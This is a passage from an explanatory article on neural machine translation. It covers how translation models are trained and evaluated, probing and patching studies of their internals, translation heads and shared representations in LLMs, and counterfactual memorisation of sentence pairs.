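# What neural machine translation models learn from data, and what it means for their robustness

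## How a translation model is trained, and what it means to ask what it learned

Neural machine translation uses an artificial neural network to translate text from one language to another. The network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers give it many sentences with human translations and adjust the parameters until it predicts those translations well, without writing in any grammar rules or dictionary entries. Google launched its Translate service in 2006 with statistical models that counted how often words and short phrases occurred, and switched to neural networks in 2016, according to Google product executive Yao (2026) in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer, the network design that nearly all current systems are based on.

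Nobody writes down the rules a translation model follows, so researchers cannot look them up after training. A network that translates well may have acquired something like grammar, a store of memorised sentences, or word associations that usually happen to work. It most likely has some of each, and the mixture determines which inputs it will get wrong.

### From sentence pairs to probabilities

A translation model learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's main yearly competition, held at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The organisers offered entrants a typical mixture of European Parliament debates, United Nations documents, TED talks, subtitles and text crawled from the web. Only some of this is careful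 professional work, so the organisers also supplied an automatic quality score for each pair, which entrants could use to discard the worst.

A network computes with numbers, so the text first has to become a sequence of subword tokens from a fixed list. Common words are single tokens, and rare words are split into pieces. A standard way to make the list is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring items that occur together most often in the corpus, until the list has some tens of thousands of entries. "House" becomes one token, while "unhouseable" might be split into "un", "house" and "able". The scheme can represent almost any word, including names that never occur in the corpus, but a single typo can change the input considerably. For example, "hosue" may become three unrelated fragments.

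The model looks up a vector for each source token, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The encoder, the first half of the network, then recomputes these vectors layer by layer, so that each depends on the tokens around it. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" is different when "river" is nearby than when "loan" is.

The operation that does this mixing is attention. At every position the network computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights. With query q, keys k_i, values v_i and key length d:

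a_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)  output = Σ_i a_i v_i

A weight of 0.9 on one token means the output consists mostly of that token's value. Training sets the parameters that produce queries, keys and values, and no one specifies which word should attend to which.

The decoder, the second half, writes the translation one token at a time. It applies attention both to the tokens it has already written and to the encoder's vectors for the source sentence, and from the result it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. One of those entries is an end marker, which stops the process. The probability of a whole translation y for a source sentence x is therefore a product:

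p(y | x) = ∏_t p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for all the tokens before it. Training tries to make this product large for the human translations in the corpus. Because products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, developers work with the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

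Suppose the source is French "Il pleut", the human translation is "It is raining", and each English word is one token (leaving the end marker aside). The model gives "It" a probability of 0.6, then "is" 0.9, then "raining" 0.8. The product is 0.432, and the loss is 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.22, about 0.84. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the product rises to 0.648 and the loss falls to about 0.43. A training run computes this loss for a small batch of pairs, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower it, moves all of them slightly that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. During training the decoder always continues from the human translator's words, even where its own first choice was different, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

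The loss has no term for meaning. If the translator had written "Rain is falling", then "Rain" would be the correct first token and "It" would be wrong, even if "It" began a sentence with the same meaning. The loss also doesn't depend on how the network arrives at its probabilities.

Once the model is trained, a search procedure has to find a probable translation among an enormous number of candidates. Beam search keeps a small, fixed number of the most probable partial translations, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the same number of the most probable results. It repeats this until the remaining candidates have reached the end marker, then returns the one with the highest probability, usually after correcting for length.

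Newer systems sometimes choose a translation by judging its quality, which plain beam search does not do. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a large language model write candidates one after another, using a prompt that asked for refinements. Language models acting as judges then compared the candidates in pairs and voted.

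### Two rules that fit the same sentences

An invented corpus of three German sentences is enough to show why a low loss leaves the question of learning open:

- "Der Hund sieht den Mann": The dog sees the man.
- "Der Mann sieht den Hund": The man sees the dog.
- "Der Arzt ruft den Mann": The doctor calls the man.

One rule that fits is to translate the words in order. Another is to put the noun with "der", which here marks the subject, before the verb, and the noun with "den", which marks the object, after it. Both rules give all three translations exactly, so two networks, one following each rule with equal confidence, would have identical loss.

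German speakers can put the object first for emphasis, so "Den Mann sieht der Hund" still means that the dog sees the man. The article rule translates this correctly, but the word-order rule produces "The man sees the dog", a fluent sentence that reverses who sees whom.

A test on new sentences may well miss the difference, because the two rules can agree on nearly every sentence in it. On a hundred new sentences with the subject first, both rules score 100 per cent. If two of the hundred put the object first, the word-order rule still scores 98. The test does detect a model that has only stored its three sentences, because such a model fails on the first new one.

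Real corpora leave less ambiguity than the toy corpus. They contain millions of sentence pairs, including many German sentences that put the object first, so a model that ignored the articles would have a higher loss. But every corpus has few examples of some things, such as rare verbs, unusual constructions and seldom-translated topics, and many rules fit those examples about equally well. A network may also combine rules, for example by following the articles for common verbs and falling back on word order for rare ones. Which rules it learns depends on its design, its random starting parameters, the order of the training data, and which solution training happens to reach first.

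Asking what a translation model learned therefore means asking which of the many procedures compatible with its training data it carries out. Researchers can investigate this by constructing inputs that the candidate procedures would translate differently, as with the fronted object above, by examining or altering the vectors inside the network, or by retraining it with part of the data removed and seeing what changes.

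### Generalisation and robustness

Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Measuring it requires knowing what the training data contained, which outsiders usually don't know for models trained on much of the web. Kocmi and colleagues tried to get around this by using recent texts, including news articles from February 2025 and an amateur story from April 2025, and human translations that agencies produced for the competition. The precaution has gaps, because the Japanese literary texts were stories from 1938 and 1942 that a digital archive had only recently posted.

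Robustness means maintaining translation quality when the input differs from the training data in a stated way. A model can be robust to misspelling or to legal language, but calling it robust without naming the difference is incomplete. The word-order rule generalises well to new subject-first sentences but is not robust to a change of word order.

Robustness is also a comparison between a model's scores on clean and altered input, which can mislead. Suppose one model drops from 40 to 30 on a quality scale when the input contains typing errors, and another drops from 22 to 20. The second is more robust by this measure, but the first is still the better choice for translating misspelt text.

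Researchers measure robustness mainly against these changes:

- Source noise, meaning errors or irregular spelling in the text to be translated: typing slips, slang, or the wrong words that a speech recogniser puts into a transcript.
- Domain shift, a difference in subject or style between the training text and the text to be translated, as when a model whose corpus consists of parliamentary debates has to translate a drug leaflet.
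- New combinations of words and structures that each occur in training, though never together.
- Misleading context, where a nearby word usually predicts one translation and this time does so wrongly. In "He paid the ferryman and climbed the bank", the word "paid" favours the wrong kind of bank.

Some of these problems have troubled the field from the start. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles included unfamiliar subject matter in their early list of neural translation's weaknesses. The problems remained in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues found that speech transcripts were the hardest material in their competition, probably because of recognition errors, and literary texts the easiest. Six specialised test sets showed that even the best systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, choosing the right grammatical gender and making words agree with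 it.

### What a quality score measures

Most of the findings in this field come as differences in an automatic score. The oldest one still in wide use is BLEU, which counts word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words it takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄), and combines them:

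BLEU = BP · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes output shorter than the reference. Evaluators add up the counts over a whole test set before applying the formula, because a single sentence often has no four-word match.

Counts of shared words and word sequences can favour a translation that reverses the meaning. Suppose the reference is "The dog sees the man". The wrong translation "The man sees the dog" shares all five of its words and three of its four word pairs with the reference. The correct translation "The dog can see the man" shares only four of its six words and two of its five word pairs. Neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference.

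COMET, a newer score, is a neural network trained on translations that people have rated. It predicts a human rating from the source sentence, the translation and the reference. Unlike BLEU, it can give credit for a paraphrase, but because it is a learned model, it may also rely on spurious patterns.

How well such scores agree with human judgments varies with the task. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces figures from the 2026 WMT evaluation of metrics, averaged over eight translation directions. The first column below shows how closely differences in score between translations of the same text follow differences in their human ratings. The second shows how closely the score's ranking of whole systems agrees with the human ranking. In both columns, 1 is perfect agreement.

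| Score | Translations of one text | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| spBLEU (BLEU on subword tokens) | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |

COMET22 does better than the BLEU variant on single texts but slightly worse on whole systems. A general language model used as a judge does better than both, which explains why such judges are becoming more common. However, a model can end up judging its own translations. In *Hy-MT3*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode has the highest average for general translation, 94.09 out of 100, but it is also one of the two judges behind that score. On a second metric, which uses an OpenAI model as judge, it ranks fourth, 0.57 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

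Human ratings are a noisy standard too. When the Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators rate the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each translation averaged 15.57 points.

Averaging can hide failures even when the scores are accurate. A system that scores 90 on every sentence of a test has the same average as one that scores 100 on nine sentences in ten and zero on the rest. An average across languages can also hide poor results in some of them. An earlier Tencent model with seven billion parameters scored 89.95 on translation between English and a set of widely used languages, but 38.81 between English and 64 lower-resource languages, none of which are among the 38 it covers.

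Errors in single tokens are the least visible in a BLEU score. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a summary of a BBC article by the Swedish outlet Realtid, relays a case from the medical translator Carol Bereuter. An AI translation had turned the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli", which makes the dose a thousand times too high. That error would hardly change the BLEU score of a leaflet of several hundred words.

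In the 2025 WMT competition, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human evaluators placed it considerably lower than the top systems. The automatic rankings already combined several trained metrics with language-model judges, so adding more metrics of the same kind was not enough to prevent this disagreement. For 2026, WMT planned to have human evaluators judge every submitted system except obvious outliers, and to stop dropping weak systems based on automatic scores.

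### Dedicated translation models and LLM translators

A dedicated translation model learns from parallel text only, usually with an encoder and a decoder. It can be small. The large version of the original transformer had 213 million parameters. An LLM translator is a large language model that learns mainly from general text and translates when instructed to. GPT-3, an early example, had 175 billion parameters. An LLM translator normally has no encoder. The instruction, the source sentence and the translation form one long sequence, and the model predicts each token from everything before it. The product formula still holds, with x as part of the preceding text.

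The training data differ far more than the formula does. An LLM trains on vast amounts of monolingual text, from which it can learn fluency and facts about the world, and on an unknown number of bilingual web pages. Researchers can retrain a small dedicated model with certain sentence pairs left out, but hardly anyone can do that with the largest LLMs. The most tightly controlled experiments on what translation models learn therefore tend to use smaller, dedicated models, and their results may or may not carry over to LLMs.

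The two kinds are also getting harder to tell apart. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, Meta's researchers train a general LLM further on translation without changing its architecture, and also build an encoder-decoder model from it. They cite a 2024 comparison in which eight LLMs still lagged behind dedicated systems on language pairs with little training data.

That finding looks dated for the strongest models. In the human rankings of Kocmi and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 language pairs. The best result for NLLB, Meta's dedicated translation model for some 200 languages, was eighth to tenth place, in English to Bhojpuri. However, NLLB is older and much smaller, so this is not a clean comparison of the two designs. In Icelandic, a human translation was still rated 20 points higher than Gemini's.

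LLMs are clearly the dominant approach among researchers. Most of the 36 teams in the 2025 competition used one. Twenty-three submissions trained an existing model further, and eight relied on prompts without any training. Commercial use is more mixed. Machine Translate's *The machine translation newsletter* (2026) lists Gemini capabilities in Google Translate, a preview of LLM translation in Microsoft's Azure Translator and a new language model behind DeepL's service for programmers. It also lists a 440-megabyte model from Tencent that runs offline on a phone in 33 languages. Yao confirms that Google uses Gemini models in Translate but doesn't give their share of the traffic, so it remains unclear how much of the world's machine translation now comes from LLMs.

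More than a billion people a month use Google to translate around a trillion words across Translate, Search, Lens and Circle to Search, Yao writes. The service works for almost 250 languages. That is roughly a thousand words per user each month, and an error in one word in a million would mean a million wrong words every month. Google's count leaves out DeepL, Microsoft, ChatGPT and Claude, as the Bulgarian outlet Таралеж's *Ерата на AI* points out in its summary of the BBC article. It also cites an estimate by the market research firm Grand View Research that direct sales of machine translation, excluding general AI subscriptions, came to about $1.4 billion in 2025.

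## Linguistic information inside the model: what is encoded and what is used

The article rule and the word-order rule give the same translation of "Der Hund sieht den Mann", so the output doesn't reveal which one a model follows. The vectors inside the network might, but their numbers are unlabeled, so nobody can identify grammatical information just by looking at them.

### Reading the vectors with a probe

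A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict a property such as part of speech. If it predicts the property well on new sentences, the vectors must contain information about it. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, applied probes to dedicated translation models in three steps:

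1. They trained the translation models, many of them on about 2.5 million sentence pairs of news, TED talks and European Parliament debates. The models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word.
2. They froze the parameters, ran sentences with known grammatical labels through the network and saved the vector for each word.
3. They trained a classifier to predict each word's label from its saved vector, and measured its accuracy on sentences that it had not seen.

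The classifier was a logistic regression. For a word with vector h, it computes the probability of label k as

p(k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

Only the weights w_k and b_k change during the third step. Belinkov and colleagues kept the classifier simple so that its accuracy would reflect the vectors, since a powerful classifier could learn much of the grammar by itself. Their classifier also received no neighbouring words, so any information it used about context had to come from the translation model.

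For German parts of speech, the probe learned from 14,498 sentences to choose among 54 labels. A finer task had 509 German labels, one of which marks "empfängt" ("receives") as a finite verb in the third person singular, present indicative. For relations between two words, such as a verb and its subject, the probe received both words' vectors. Many words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so a probe can score well just by recognising them. The researchers therefore also scored a baseline that gave every word its most frequent label.

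The translation models learned a good deal of grammar from training data that had no grammatical labels. Word form and part of speech were easiest to recover from the lower layers, which are closest to the input, while word meaning and relations between distant words were easier to recover from the higher layers. Models that read single characters encoded word form better, especially for rare and unknown words, but models that read subword tokens encoded relations between words better. The vectors in multilingual models held more linguistic information than those in models for a single language pair, though the multilingual models were trained on about four times as many sentence pairs.

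A probe can show that the vectors contain certain information, but not that the model relies on it when it translates. In "Den Mann sieht der Hund", the encoder mixes the vector for "Mann" with those around it, so it probably carries a trace of "den", and a probe could learn from this trace that the man is the object. But the decoder might not use this trace and might follow the word order instead. The probe could then be equally accurate on a model that translates the sentence correctly and on one that swaps the subject and object. A probe may also fail even though the information is there, because a simple classifier can't pick it up in that form.

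Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise the same complaint in research on LLM translators. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, they call earlier studies of neuron activity and intermediate vectors "observational" and argue that these studies don't explain the computation behind a translation.

### Changing the network and watching the output

Researchers can find out what a model uses by changing something inside it and measuring how the output changes. In a transformer, they often change attention heads. Every layer runs the attention operation several times in parallel, and each of these parallel operations is a head, with its own parameters for the queries, keys and values. The encoder of a typical dedicated translation model has 48 heads.

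Ablation switches off a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many inputs, which removes what it contributed about the current input. Patching is more selective, and involves saving a component's output from a run on one input and inserting it into a run on another. Suppose the part of the vectors that carries grammatical case in "Der Mann sieht den Hund" were patched into "Den Mann sieht der Hund". If the English output changed from "The dog sees the man" to "The man sees the dog", the model would be using case. If the output stayed the same, the model would probably be relying on something else.

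Interventions can also mislead. Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so careful studies compare the result with the effect of removing randomly chosen heads. If removing a head does no damage, that is only weak evidence that the head does nothing, because other heads sometimes compensate for a missing one. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off heads one at a time in an LLM that answered English and Hindi questions, and gives such compensation as one possible reason why many removals made no difference.

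Dedicated translation models seem to depend on few of their attention heads. Elena Voita's overview *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* describes a method that traces each prediction back through the network and averages each head's contribution over a dataset. Only a few heads mattered much, and they had recognisable roles: some attended to a neighbouring position, some linked verbs with their subjects or objects, and one attended to rare tokens. Tracing contributions is still a form of observation, but the 2019 paper behind this result also concluded that developers can prune the remaining heads.

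### The order in which a dedicated model learns

Probes and ablations usually describe a finished model, but Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, studied how models change during training. They trained dedicated models to translate from English into Russian and German, and examined their output at many points during training. The models first learned to imitate the target language, then to translate roughly word by word, and finally to reorder the words properly.

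To measure how closely the network imitated the target language, they built simple statistical models from counts of two- to five-token sequences on the target side of the corpus. These models give high scores to text made of frequent sequences. The translations' scores rose sharply at the very start of training and went well above those of human translations, so the network was producing stock phrases. For the first 500 parameter updates, the English–Russian model produced only the ten most frequent tokens. It then produced frequent pairs of tokens, and later longer phrases, mostly with little connection to the source sentence. A separate analysis of how much each prediction depended on the source supports this, as the source's influence fell at first and rose later.

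Voita and colleagues measured word translation with BLEU and the share of positions where the model ranked the correct next token first. Both measures were already good after about 20,000 updates, a quarter of the training run. Accuracy reached its final level very quickly for frequent tokens and rose more slowly for rare ones.

Between 40,000 and 80,000 updates, BLEU rose by only 0.4. Reordering was still changing, however. To measure it, the researchers had an alignment program match the words of each source sentence with those of the model's translation, then compared the two orders. One of their measures, the Kendall tau distance, is the share of word pairs that appear in opposite orders:

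K = (number of word pairs in opposite orders) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of words. A word-by-word translation has a distance of 0. Translating "Den Mann sieht der Hund" as "The dog sees the man" takes the German words in the order 4, 5, 3, 1, 2. Eight of the ten word pairs are in reverse order, so the distance K is 0.8. Reordering this extensive is rare in practice, and the human Russian translations in the study averaged 0.06. A second measure counts the blocks of words that stay together, which is three in this example. By both measures, the machine translations kept moving away from the source order even after BLEU and token accuracy had stopped improving.

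A model that hasn't fully learned to reorder words can make mistakes that seem to have another cause. Russian can't express "axis configuration" in the English word order, and one partly trained model left out "configuration". A developer who saw only the output might conclude that the model didn't know the word.

The sequence was the same in a recurrent network and in a decoder-only transformer, the design that LLMs use. On English–Russian, the decoder-only model scored 34.16 BLEU, close to the standard transformer's 35.93 and above the recurrent network's 30.14. But its reorderings were much simpler than the standard transformer's, and about as simple as the recurrent network's. This decoder-only model was small and trained only on parallel text, so the result may not hold for LLMs.

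In the German example, a model that has just reached the word-by-word stage behaves much as if it followed the word-order rule. Voita and colleagues connect their findings with research on shortcut features, easy patterns that networks pick up before harder ones. They didn't test sentences with the object first, but a developer who stops training when BLEU levels off probably gets a model that translates such sentences worse than it would have with more training.

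### Translations in an LLM's training data

General language models aren't trained specifically to translate, so the source of their translation ability is less obvious. One source is text that happens to contain two languages. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for such text in the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. They call it incidental bilingualism, because nobody had included it for the sake of translation.

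The researchers cut the training documents into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens and ran a program that labels the language of every token. About 1.4 per cent of the pieces contained both English and another language. The researchers read 100 pieces that the program had labelled as English and French. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had related content, such as an English summary of a French text. Most of the others contained names and book titles in the original language, unrelated texts from the same web page, or conversations that switched between languages.

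To count the translations, they used a neural network that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language, and looked for close matches within each piece. This produced more than 30 million sentence pairs linking English with 44 other languages. Only 0.34 per cent of the pieces contained such a pair, but the total was large because PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens. The pairs were of decent quality. A dedicated French–English model trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for one trained on the same amount of data from the WMT competition.

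Finding translations in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned from them, just as finding information with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller versions of PaLM from scratch, with one and eight billion parameters, removing first the translations from the training data, then all other bilingual text, then all non-English text. They replaced what they removed with other text to keep the amount of data the same. The table gives average BLEU for translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no example translations in the prompt.

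| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up 0.5 per cent of the training examples. Without them, the smaller model lost more than half its score, while the larger one lost only 1.8 points. Even the English-only version could translate somewhat, though only from languages in Latin script, and the filters probably let some foreign text through. The larger models were also likely undertrained, because both sizes were trained on the same amount of text. The experiment shows that incidental translations help and that a bigger model can partly make up for their absence, but it doesn't show how much today's far larger models depend on them.

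The search also revealed a mismatch between PaLM's training data and the prompts researchers normally used. The prompts marked the place for the translation with the language's English name, such as "French:", while the training data often had the native name, "Français:". Switching to native names raised the average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a character-based metric. Most of the gain came from a rise in the share of outputs in the requested language, from 69 to 97 per cent. With five example translations in the prompt, the choice of name made no difference. PaLM could evidently translate these sentences much better than its original scores indicated, but it often wrote in the wrong language.

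### Separate heads for language and meaning

Choosing the output language and preserving the meaning also depend on different parts of an LLM. Researchers first looked for these parts using single words. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, prompts asking for the Chinese word for "cloud", and altered prompts with "Nothing" in place of the target language. They patched components between the two and found that fewer than 5 per cent of the attention heads had much influence on the answer. Switching off the important heads sharply reduced English-to-Chinese accuracy, while switching off random ones changed it by no more than about 2 per cent.

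Whole sentences are harder to study, because no single token contains the answer. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to sentences in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, covering 20 directions, from English into ten languages and back. The normal prompt contained no instruction, only five sentences with their translations and a new sentence to translate. The study also used two altered prompts. In one, the example translations were correct but in a mix of other languages, so the model could no longer tell which language to write. In the other, random sentences in the right language replaced the translations, so the examples no longer showed that the meaning should stay the same.

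For each head, the researchers took its average output on normal prompts, inserted it into a run on a spoiled prompt, and measured how far this restored the probability of the correct next token:

Δ_h = log p(y | c̃, a_h ← ā_h) − log p(y | c̃)

Here c̃ is the spoiled prompt, y is the correct token, a_h is the output of head h, and ā_h is its average on normal prompts. They measured this at the position in the sentence where the predictions from the normal and spoiled prompts differed most.

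Only five to ten heads, less than 1 per cent of the total, had a clearly larger effect than the rest, and they were largely the same ones in all 20 directions. The heads that restored the language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning. Lasnier and colleagues listed the top 5 per cent of heads for each, and of the heads on either list, only 13 per cent were on both.

They then used the heads to make the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 translate without an instruction or examples. They gave it only a sentence and, as it generated text, added the average outputs of about 1 per cent of the heads of each kind. The translations were about as good as with an explicit instruction. Using only the language heads or only the meaning heads gave poor results. Taking the meaning heads' vectors from a different language pair reduced quality only a little, except where Wolof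 was involved, a language the model handles badly anyway.

The effect of ablation depended on the translation direction. Without 1 per cent of the language heads, the model could no longer write consistently in a language other than English and switched languages mid-sentence. Translations into English stayed in English, probably because English dominates the training data and the model writes it by default. Removing the meaning heads did the most damage to translation into English. Translation into other languages declined more slowly when they were removed, with the model copying source text and translating poorly. Removing random heads did much less harm in both directions.

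It is less certain how far this amounts to a map of translation in LLMs, because the result depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to the Llama 2 model that Zhang and colleagues had studied. Four of the five most important heads from the word experiments were identified as language heads, as one would expect after replacing the language name with "Nothing". But the head that Zhang and colleagues had ranked first had almost no effect.

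### The shared-representation hypothesis

Meaning vectors that work for several language pairs suggest that LLMs don't have a separate procedure for each pair. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose that an LLM encodes the source sentence in internal features shared between languages, then generates the translation from those features. An interlingua is a language-neutral representation of meaning, which translation researchers have wanted since the 1950s. They also propose that the model uses largely the same mechanisms to process and generate text in a single language.

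If this is right, how well a model translates from one language into another should depend on how good it is at each language, with little left over for the particular combination. Brinton and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with eight billion parameters. A simple sum of one effect for the source language and one for the target language explained 93 per cent of the variation in BLEU for Llama and 88 per cent for Aya. They also predicted BLEU from multiple-choice tests in each language:

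BLEU = β₀ + β_S·l_S + β_T·l_T

Here l_S and l_T are the model's test scores in the source and target languages. The formula explained 73.9 per cent of the variation for Llama, and adding the product of the two scores raised this only to 74.1 per cent. The product is a narrow test, though, because it depends on how good the model is at each language and not on how similar the languages are. It would hardly reveal a special procedure for, say, Spanish and Portuguese.

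Patching gives more direct evidence. For all 56 translation directions among eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, Brinton and colleagues measured how much more probability the model assigned to a correct translation when given the matching source sentence than when given a different one. They then estimated how much of this difference passed through each attention head. Some heads were among the 20 most influential in every direction, and their effect almost always had the same sign.

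The researchers used three controls, because a head might look important merely because it helps to write fluent text or reacts to any change in the input. In one control the model copied a sentence in the same language, and in the other two neither of the compared texts matched the source. In Llama, the ten leading heads had 5.2 times as much effect in real translation as in the unmatched control that used two languages, and the gap to the same-language controls was similar. So these heads carry some information about the match between a sentence and its translation.

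Even so, these heads are not used only for translation. Switching off ten of them lowered BLEU in all eight target languages, by roughly twice as much as switching off random heads from the same layers. It also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in a single language, and had a smaller effect on judging grammar. Lasnier and colleagues tested their heads only on translation, so some of their "translation heads" may have wider uses. However, the two studies look for different things, since changing the examples finds heads that carry information about which task to do, while changing the source sentence finds heads that carry the sentence's content.

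The third test used Xhosa, a South African language on which Llama is weak. Brinton and colleagues trained the model further on 100 million tokens, either of paired Xhosa and English sentences or of unpaired text, mostly Xhosa. Its score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 BLEU to 24.88 with the pairs and to 24.81 with the unpaired text. In a smaller Aya model, the unpaired text produced 73 per cent of the gain from pairs. Llama's French-to-English score fell by more than four points after training on pairs, but by only one after training on the unpaired text, which included some French.

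This is consistent with the finding that incidental translations help, because Llama had already finished its original training and had presumably seen plenty of bilingual text. Brinton and colleagues say that parallel text may be necessary for the shared features to form. They also expect models to have other translation mechanisms, and they tested no model larger than eight billion parameters.

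The shared features may also be biased towards English. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama 2 translate the word for "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, its intermediate vectors were closer to the English word than to the others through much of the upper half of the network. They suggest that the model uses English as a bridge. If so, translation between two other languages might lose a distinction that both make but English doesn't, though their experiment didn't test this.

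### Consequences for robustness

The studies of attention heads support treating some translation failures separately. Lasnier and colleagues say that LLM translators' most common faults include writing in the wrong language. If different heads control language and meaning, a developer may be able to correct the language without changing the meaning. But correcting the language won't by itself fix a poor translation. Lasnier and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to steer heads that reduced wrong-language output without improving translation quality.

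When languages share parts of a model, encoding Xhosa better should improve translation from Xhosa into every language the model generates well, which matters most where parallel text is scarce. But a fault in a shared part could also affect many language pairs at once, and testing only a few of them might not reveal how far it extends.

None of this shows how the models handle unusual input. Both 2026 studies of heads used clean sentences from the same multilingual test collection, without spelling errors or unfamiliar subject matter. The effects they report are averages over many such sentences, and a head that matters on average may contribute little to a rare construction. Neither study tested what the model uses to determine who does what to whom, which the patching experiment with the German articles would test.

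A shared representation would not prevent misreadings either. If a model follows word order in "Den Mann sieht der Hund" ("The dog sees the man"), its internal features will represent a man who sees a dog, and it will make the same mistake fluently in every language it translates into.

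## Memorised sentence pairs: when they help and when they make a model fragile

Working translation models generalise from their training data, but they also memorise some of it. A correct translation of a training sentence could come from either, and training the model again without that sentence pair shows which. If the probability of the translation falls sharply, the original model had memorised the pair, but if it stays about the same, the model could produce the translation from what it had learned elsewhere.

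### Models with and without a sentence pair

Counterfactual memorisation is the size of that drop. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, define it for a source sentence x and its translation y as

CM(x, y) = p_in(y | x) − p_out(y | x)

The training memorisation, p_in, comes from models that had the pair in their training data, and the generalisation score, p_out, comes from models that didn't.

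The probability of a whole sentence shrinks with every additional token, which would make long and short sentences impossible to compare. Dankers and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities and average it over the models:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_m (∏_t p_m(y_t | y_<t, x))^(1/ℓ)

M is the number of models and ℓ the number of tokens in the translation. For "It is raining", with token probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.432, about 0.76. One unexpected word is enough to give a sentence a low score. If the model gave "raining" a probability of only 0.01, the geometric mean would fall to 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would still be 0.50.

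Two English–Dutch pairs from their data show the difference between memorising and generalising. The Dutch translation of "Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change" leaves out the adventure and mentions only that "we were in Alaska". Models that had trained on this pair gave the translation a score of 0.80, and the others gave it 0.22, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.80 − 0.22 = 0.58. A model can't infer this omission from the English sentence, so it has to learn it from the pair itself. The second pair has a nearly word-for-word translation of "Leave a few empty rows and columns on either side of the values". Models that had trained on it gave the translation 0.85, and the others gave it 0.55, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.30.

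A small difference can mean either that models translate a pair well without training on it or that they fail to learn it even when they do. In another pair, the Dutch translator (or a program) had rendered "one big lie" as "one big life". Its scores were 0.28 and 0.14, and the difference is small because even the models that had trained on the pair hadn't learned it. Dankers and colleagues therefore plot every pair on a map, with the two scores as coordinates. Easy pairs lie near the top of the diagonal, pairs that the models never learn lie near the bottom, and memorised pairs lie away from the diagonal.

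Retraining a model without one sentence pair at a time would take far too much computation. For image recognition, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had avoided this by training many models on random subsets of the data and comparing, for each example, the models trained on it with those that weren't. Dankers and colleagues did the same for translation from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian, using a million sentence pairs for each language. They trained 40 transformers per language on random halves of the data, so each sentence pair was in the training data of about 20 models and missing from about 20. Scores from one set of 20 models correlated at 0.94 with scores from the other 20, which is high enough to treat them as a property of the sentence pair and the corpus rather than an accident of one training run.

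### Which pairs the models memorise

Sentence pairs tend to be memorised more when they are long or contain rare words or words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces. The frequency of the rarest token in the translation had a rank correlation of −0.46 with counterfactual memorisation, where −1 would mean that rarer always goes with more memorised. The correlation was 0.40 for heavy splitting in the source, 0.37 for heavy splitting in the translation, and 0.26 for source length. These correlations are moderate, and the features overlap because the words that the tokeniser splits are mostly rare.

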